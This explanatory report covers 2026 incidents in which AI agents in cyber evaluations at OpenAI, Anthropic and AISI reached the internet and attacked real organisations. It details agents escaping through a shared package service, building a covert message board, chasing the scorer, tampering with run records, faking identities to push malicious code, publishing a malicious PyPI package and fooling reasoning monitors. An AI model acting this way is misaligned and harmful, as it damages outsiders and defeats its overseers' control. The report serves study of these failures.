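In the published version, an agent has to submit the right flag and pass a check by a second AI agent, which reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran its own version without this check, but the agents did not know that.

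OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had also switched off misuse classifiers to measure the models' maximum ability. This is normal in capability evaluations, and Wang and colleagues had disabled safeguards too. But OpenAI's agents lacked other protections that its products have, including standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

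### A sealed environment with a shared service

OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that each agent worked in its own isolated software container, with no direct connection to the internet. But the agents needed ordinary software tools to write exploits, and installing such tools usually means downloading packages from public sites. OpenAI therefore gave the agents access to an internal package service, made by another company, which downloaded packages on request and kept copies.

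The package service needed an internet connection, although the agents had none. It served many agents at once, through a shared login until early July, and did not hide one agent's activity from another. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents off the internet and, in most tests, apart from each other. Both barriers depended on the same software, and previously unknown flaws in it gave the agents a way out.

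### Warnings from May to July

The agents had begun to misuse the package service two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried, unsuccessfully, to get out through the package service. On 12 May another agent left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents were also using the service to reach the internet.

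An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the message board or what it meant.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, which continued for another week.

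Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down. Responders then found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control, and took the service offline on 5 July. They rebuilt it, which also erased the message board, stopped giving new agents the shared login, and reported the flaw to the service's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in two weeks later. OpenAI stopped the test on 5 July and repaired the flaw it had found, but the agents then escaped through a different one. Even so, an earlier stop would have given staff more time to work out what the agents were doing. By early July two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message board, yet the leaders in charge still treated the outage mainly as a security problem in one product.

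Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a summary for general readers published the same day that they "should have" done so.

### The break-in

Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about a day after testing resumed. That evening, an agent that could not solve its task left a request for help in the rebuilt service, and other agents found the request and replied.

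The best account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it after examining the agents' messages and records. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

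OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and at most about 6 per cent of them used the board. But of 533 agents active there during the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

The agents divided the work, with some searching for login details, some looking for flaws, and some handing out assignments. One coordinator sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents close to the end of their runs also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent working alone could not have learned much from such an experiment, since its run would have ended.

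On 9 July agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. Modal's own platform was not compromised. On 10 July an agent found 14 working logins for Hugging Face users already exposed on the public internet. On 11 July agents used exposed logins and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into its production servers, which its customers depend on. Less than 13 hours after first running a command there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

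The agents ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to hold material related to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents had enough access to do far more damage, and their narrow aim is probably a large part of why they didn't.

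Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. A few refused to take part, and one talked another out of emailing a dataset's owner through the hacked application. Most carried on, including one that reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried. Some noted that they had no obvious way to do so. A working channel for reporting problems might have produced at least one warning, although the agents that reported problems to the message board did not seem to look for a way to take them further.

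### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the intrusion. A language model separated real signals from routine noise in the company's security data, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. Staff fixed the flaws the agents had used, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

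The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the last action the company recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours later. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face did not give the time of its first alert, so the delay could have come from slow detection or slow containment. The attack took place mostly over a weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this had not always happened before.

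At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment without any action by Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but could not find out why. The remaining agents copied private code that night and the next, before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents worked out the order in which they happened, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity in hours instead of the usual days. The company ran the agents on its own computers using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after filters on the commercial models it tried first had blocked the work.

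Hugging Face's later timeline covers about 17,600 actions. It begins on 9 July, two days before the agents entered the company's systems, because responders had recovered some of the agents' own logs from the hacked application at Modal. Few victims of a break-in get such a detailed record from the attacker's side, and it let Hugging Face match the agents' commands with activity on its own servers.

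### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model powered the agent or who had started it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI learned of its role because agents were by then attacking OpenAI too. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts linked to the package service. Agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that day. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in and that its own investigation had found an address belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed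 its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and over eleven days after they had first regained internet access. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model from the one that led the attack. They found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. So more than one model behaved this way, and a later agent could benefit from an earlier break-in it had taken no part in.

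OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents also used exposed logins to enter one account on each of four other services. In two of those accounts, they did nothing beyond reading data.

Schneier on Security asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under American computer crime law, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. The worm's author was convicted, but he had released it on purpose. Nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face, so intent would be much harder to prove. The same problem would arise under British law.

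### Why the agents went so far

Tasks without a known solution were a large part of the cause. According to OpenAI, no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). Such tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved (93 per cent ÷ 198 compared with 7 per cent ÷ 700).

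Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved through the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models had obtained some of the other flags without using the intended flaw, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. If the second explanation is right, OpenAI's scores on this test overstated how well its models could exploit a given flaw.

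The impossible tasks mattered more because the agents did not give up. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and some agents had budgets large enough to run for several days, compared with two hours in the published study. The more reasoning an agent was allowed, the more likely it was to find and use the message board. The effects of task difficulty and running time are hard to separate, because an agent that solves its task early stops before it has much chance to explore its environment.

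Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward for the copy, which made such shortcuts more likely. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that attempts to probe or exploit the surrounding systems became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

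OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to cooperate in some settings, using an approved tool. The company thinks this habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. The research model was also being trained during the weeks when agents could use the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. By July, agents running on that model were repeating a method that had worked before.

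The shared login let agents read and leave messages in the package service without exploiting any flaw, and in June they used it to gain administrator control. Removing it was sensible, but the agents did not need it after the rebuild because parts of the service accepted requests from anyone on the internal network. The service therefore still connected agents that were supposed to work alone.

### Stealing the answers or fooling the scorer?

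OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its July disclosure that they did so to obtain test solutions, and in its technical report it again described them as looking for answers online. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in its timeline. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

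In a short summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, which gave them the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they hoped to find records of other test runs on Hugging Face that would show how the check worked and how to get around it. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own runs, though the investigators found only small-scale tests of this.

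OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When restricted to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60 per cent as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly interested in solutions or records. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and the categories overlap because an agent might want another agent's records for either purpose.

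The investigators still have better evidence on motive than Hugging Face, which could see what the agents took but had to infer why. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' written reasoning, although the AI Security Institute's work on cheating has shown that such reasoning can leave out important things. OpenAI's general summary is also closer to the investigators' view than its technical report is. The summary describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy an imagined scorer, days after they had found the right flag.

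The two explanations suggest different fixes. If the agents were looking for answers, evaluators could make a repeat less likely by keeping solutions off the internet. If they were trying to get past a check on their methods, hiding the solutions would not have helped, and a stricter check could make future agents more likely to tamper with it. In both cases, it would help to remove impossible tasks and reward agents for reporting that they are stuck.

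### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. During the first two visits they had records from only about 285 agents, and their account changed substantially as they received more. By the end they had the records of about 1,300 agents and the contents of the main message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents whose records they had accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, so the data seem good enough to support the overall picture.

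The investigation's scope was narrower. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. That period excluded the message boards in May, the training that encouraged them and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of why its staff missed the warnings and how the model came to behave as it did.

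OpenAI asked the investigators to consider whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable, and the impossible tasks clearly did contribute. But it directed some attention to a test that other people had designed, while the training of OpenAI's own model was out of scope.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings. It limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld details about the research model's training and the agents' budgets. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment for the work, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

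The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attacking models, to read the records because many of them ran to millions of tokens. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, although they saw no sign of this. The message counts and the timeline are therefore more reliable than the classifications of what the agents were thinking.

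### Would ordinary safeguards have prevented it?

After the incident, OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model attacks surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. Using the scaffold and standing instructions from OpenAI's products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the July records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

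A fall of that size is good evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on how an operator sets up the model. It also suggests that OpenAI could have kept some protections without spoiling the measurement, since an agent that stays within scope can still show how well it exploits the assigned program. But a simple rule was not enough, because the agents' instructions in July told them to use only the intended flaw, and they still spent days looking for a way round that rule.

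The result cannot show that the same agents would have behaved safely in July. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and reports a relative fall without giving the underlying rates or naming the model. The new test may have used a different model from the one that led the attack, because OpenAI had locked that research model away.

OpenAI also does not report whether the agents in the new test could contact each other. In July, messages from other agents sometimes persuaded a hesitant agent to continue, a pressure that an agent tested alone would not face. One agent paused because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline.

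Even a real hundredfold reduction might not be enough at this scale. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would have been left, and it took only one to find the exposed logins and share them. But seven agents might never have built a message board useful enough for others to join. Nobody can tell from a single percentage which effect would have been stronger.

OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It also says that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had improved the monitor with the July behaviour in mind, so catching the same behaviour again is an easy test. Someone also has to stop the run after an alert. On 27 June,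 OpenAI staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. OpenAI has since rewritten its rules for acting on alerts.

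## Tests with open internet access at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws to get online. In the two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and AISI each reported tests in which agents had acted against real people or organisations without breaking out of a sandbox. In Anthropic's tests, the internet connection was open by mistake and the agents had been told it did not exist, while AISI had opened it on purpose. In both cases, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 produced the behaviour that worried investigators most.

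### A connection nobody knew was open

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic went through 141,006 past runs in which one of its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found suspicious transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did) on the first day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified six runs in which agents had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

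All six took place in environments supplied by Irregular, a security company that builds tests for AI developers. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise against a made-up company. Anthropic told the agent in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says that neither knew about the open connection until the July review.

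The prompt also did not limit where the agent could look for the flag. In the Stanford study, by contrast, the agents had a list of permitted addresses and a person watched every run. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring would have exposed its problem sooner.

Anthropic does not say which company was supposed to close the connection, but says it is approaching the repairs as if it were responsible. Irregular was conducting a separate investigation when Anthropic published its account. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment, so each may have assumed that the other had checked whether the prompt matched the environment, though Anthropic's account alone is not enough to confirm this.

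### What happened to the real organisations

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which had almost the same name as the made-up target. After failing to find the flag on the intended target, the agent came across the company's website and attacked it. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considers the most serious damage in the three incidents. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account. In all four runs, the agent eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

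Mythos 5 carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

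The agent spent most of the session getting the package published, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed. Early on, it had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

The third victim was a company attacked by an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The exercise's target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into the company's application. It later recognised that the system belonged to a real company unconnected with the exercise, declared it out of scope and stopped.

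Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incident dated from April, so the agents' activity had gone undiscovered for up to three months.

### A fourth incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a case from January, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. It tried to give up seven more times.

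Unable to quit, the agent broke into an outsider's machine, took administrative control and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens. Anthropic is less worried about this case than the others because the agent tried to abandon the task. That is a reasonable judgement of the model, but the agent's attempt to quit did not reduce the harm to the machine's owner.

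The first review had missed this run because the AI agent it used to search the records overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the scan, which found no others of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly suggests that the scan brought the incidents to light.

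### Three days at AISI

AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, according to its *Incident Report*. Misuse classifiers were switched off, and agents had internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

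In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

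Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left hidden instructions for other people's AI assistants. A member of the public who was suspicious of one piece of code opened it in an isolated environment. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. OpenAI's agents had organised themselves similarly on their message board, but on a far larger scale.

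AISI found no evidence that harm resulted, but writes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by a model that had not been specifically instructed to deceive.

On 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

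The response to the alert was fast, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and the agent drew attention only because it used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that had kept to ordinary connections might have continued longer. The sandbox held, and no agent tried to escape it or attack AISI's own systems.

### Why the two rates are not comparable

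The Anthropic and AISI figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs went wrong, or about 0.004 per cent, and ten of AISI's 122 did, or about 8 per cent, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high.

| | Anthropic's first review | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 141,006 past runs with possible internet access | 122 runs of one evaluation |
| What counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations |
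| Runs counted | 6 | 10 |
| Method | Search by an AI agent | Automated scan and expert review |

Anthropic's count of 141,006 runs includes every run in which access was possible, whether or not the agent had any reason to look for it. A ten-minute run that solved an easy puzzle counts as much as a day-long run on an impossible task. The seven runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic does not break down the total by length, difficulty or model.

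The two organisations also counted different outcomes. Anthropic's count of six excludes attacks on real companies that did not get in, so AISI's most serious case, a failed attack, would not qualify. Adding the January run to the six does not give a corrected rate of seven in 141,006, because that run was not in the group Anthropic first searched.

The cases in both counts are also clustered. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from one exercise with an unfortunate name, and some of AISI's agents built on what earlier ones had left online. Repeating a faulty exercise another thousand times could greatly change either rate even if the models stayed the same.

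Comparing models within AISI's evaluation is more informative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent) were affected, compared with one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3 per cent) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour, Mythos 5 would have at least nine of the ten affected runs by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the calculation assumes that no run influenced another.

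### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic's July explanation relied heavily on what its models believed. Attacking a simulated machine harms nobody, so an agent that attacks a real machine while sincerely and reasonably believing it is simulated has made a factual mistake. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the prompt gave it some reason to think so.

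In September Anthropic reported experiments that cast doubt on this explanation. Its researchers cut the Mythos 5 transcript at chosen points, asked questions or changed the evidence, and let the model continue. Another model simulated the replies from the outside world, so the agent's actions had no real effects.

First, they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly described incoming evidence as real at only about 1 per cent of its steps. The model could therefore recognise a real system, but it interpreted the same evidence differently during the task.

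Soon after the agent had committed to publishing the package, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems, but almost none did by the time it published. The agent was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the researchers described the question as private (27 per cent compared with 13).

The most telling experiment changed the evidence just before the agent settled on its plan. Given signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent, as before. If the model had been willing to attack mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

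Suspecting that it had reached a real machine did not stop the agent. But when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never continued with its original plan, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The agent stopped in 90 per cent of replays when it was reminded of the exercise's limits immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that an agent's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue what it is doing, which would also help explain why this agent kept dismissing new evidence.

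None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew its target was real and lied about it. Tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity found signs that Mythos 5 considered the environment real at 19 per cent of the steps where it wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. But those tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

### The same gap in AISI's case

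AISI carried out similar experiments on its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the transcript just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary that the agent used as its memory. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

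After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. An operator would normally put such a ban in the main instructions, where it might have worked better.

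The two organisations' experiments are stronger evidence together than alone, because the teams studied different incidents and found the same gap between what the model said and what it did. The gap also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. Of seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, six often attacked in conditions where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

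The investigators also examined the models' stated reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. Mythos 5 commonly argued that an AI maintained the project because it contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the instructions weren't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. Random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion, so the researchers suspect motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that starts from a convenient conclusion.

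Many attacks involved no such argument. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the attempts in which the model attacked. In the rest, the agent may never have considered such harm.

### What stopped the other two models

Opus 4.7 attacked without assuming that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers questioned it at various points in the attack, it said in 89 per cent of answers that the target was a real company, and in 75 per cent that it had permission to be there. Its only grounds were that the site was reachable from the exercise and that its name matched. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

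Prohibitions on access affected the model's behaviour more than evidence that the business was real. In unaltered replays, the model accessed or attacked the real site about 69 per cent of the time. With a record showing that the business had existed for years, the figure was about 67 per cent. A notice on the site prohibiting access cut it to 23 per cent, mostly harmless reading of public pages or data requests. A direct ban in the agent's instructions cut it to zero. For this model, a written scope would probably have prevented the incident.

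The research model looked best in July because it stopped on its own, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

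This model was much easier to stop earlier in the run. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where its target had disappeared, and added an instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns in every replay. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit but could not. At least two of the four incidents might therefore have ended harmlessly if the agents had had a working way to quit.

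### The difficulty of testing this in a simulation

Anthropic also built simulated exercises with no solution inside the permitted scope and ran eight of its models on them. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent, and Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent. The tester, an AI model, tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to the models' behaviour in ordinary use.

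Whenever the three larger models did serious harm, they had first described the surroundings, or at least the people in them, as fake in their reasoning. In this case they were right. A model that attacks only simulated people might be safe in the real world, or it might mistake real people for simulated ones, and it would get the same score either way.

Suspecting a test can also improve a model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models generally did not attack when they suspected a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended and respect limits). They think this may partly explain why Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model they tested, did so well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement with Anthropic over whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of being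 tested. Both explanations could be true. Suspecting a hacking exercise gives a model an excuse to attack, while suspecting a check on its conduct gives it a reason not to. In either case, its behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it believed the situation was real.

OpenAI's models behave similarly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in fully simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

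AISI's researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real. After July that seems the safer approach, since Mythos 5 had said that a security company and a maintainer were not real when they were.

These false explanations can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers gave it only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. Reading the agent's reasoning made misbehaviour harder to catch in this case, the opposite of what OpenAI's experience had suggested.

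### An operational failure or an alignment failure?

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, pointing out that the models had received false information, used an open connection and pursued only the assigned task. AISI, by contrast, said that faulty prompts did not fully explain its agents' behaviour. It acknowledged that some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, but said that some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

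The core of Anthropic's argument is sound, because none of its four incidents would have happened without internet access, whatever the models were like. In the replays, a clear ban stopped Opus 4.7 and permission to quit stopped the research model, which also shows how much the set-up contributed.

But the open connection does not explain why the models behaved so differently. Opus 4.7 thought it had permission, Mythos 5 explained away the evidence, and the research model eventually stopped. These were different exercises, so the comparison is loose, but Anthropic's simulated tests gave every model the same kind of impossible task and the rates still ranged from 12 to 82 per cent.

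AISI's incident is an even better test of the July explanation, because the false statement about the internet was absent. AISI meant its agents to go online, yet Mythos 5 still referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". The misleading prompt may have encouraged Mythos 5's mistake at Anthropic, but the model could make much the same mistake without it.

AISI gives less detail to support its own claim. Its public summary omits how many of the ten runs had the faulty prompt, and a solvable task can still be hard enough that an agent looks for shortcuts. AISI had also not told its agents to avoid social engineering, because it thought models trained to behave well would not need that instruction. Still, the later experiments support AISI's position, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after reading an instruction not to.

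Anthropic has since come to largely share AISI's view. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

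Anthropic also disclosed a decision that may have made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which had practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle. Anthropic suspected that this practice made the model lazy, and its employees found the other version much more usable, so it released that one. It now says removing those tasks was a mistake. When it trained a comparable version with more of them, the average score for biased reasoning fell from 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

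Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Its training may have contributed, because many of the exercises take place on fake websites, where a model is usually correct if it assumes its surroundings are simulated. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes used that assumption to excuse reckless acts such as paying with a colleague's card.

The Next Web blames the evaluation supply chain, because all four of Anthropic's incidents involved one supplier. That explains why the connection was open in Anthropic's tests, but AISI deliberately allowed internet access on its own systems and saw similar behaviour from the same model. A better supplier would have spared Anthropic's four victims, but Mythos 5 would still have had the same weakness the next time someone gave it a hard task and internet access.

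### METR's reviews

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the organisations that ran the tests or trained the model. Anthropic and AISI shared and discussed transcripts before publishing separate analyses in October, which gives each some check on the other, but both have asked METR for an outside review.

In September, Anthropic announced a signed agreement that gives METR an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported a broader arrangement in October that lets METR's researchers use internal systems much as staff do. These terms are wider than those OpenAI set for its outside investigators. Järviniemi and colleagues reported that AISI was also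 giving METR its transcripts.

A separate METR document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assesses part of a general August report on Anthropic's risks. It is not an independent investigation of the break-ins, though it is easy to mistake for the result of one. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on that report, and Anthropic could veto publication.

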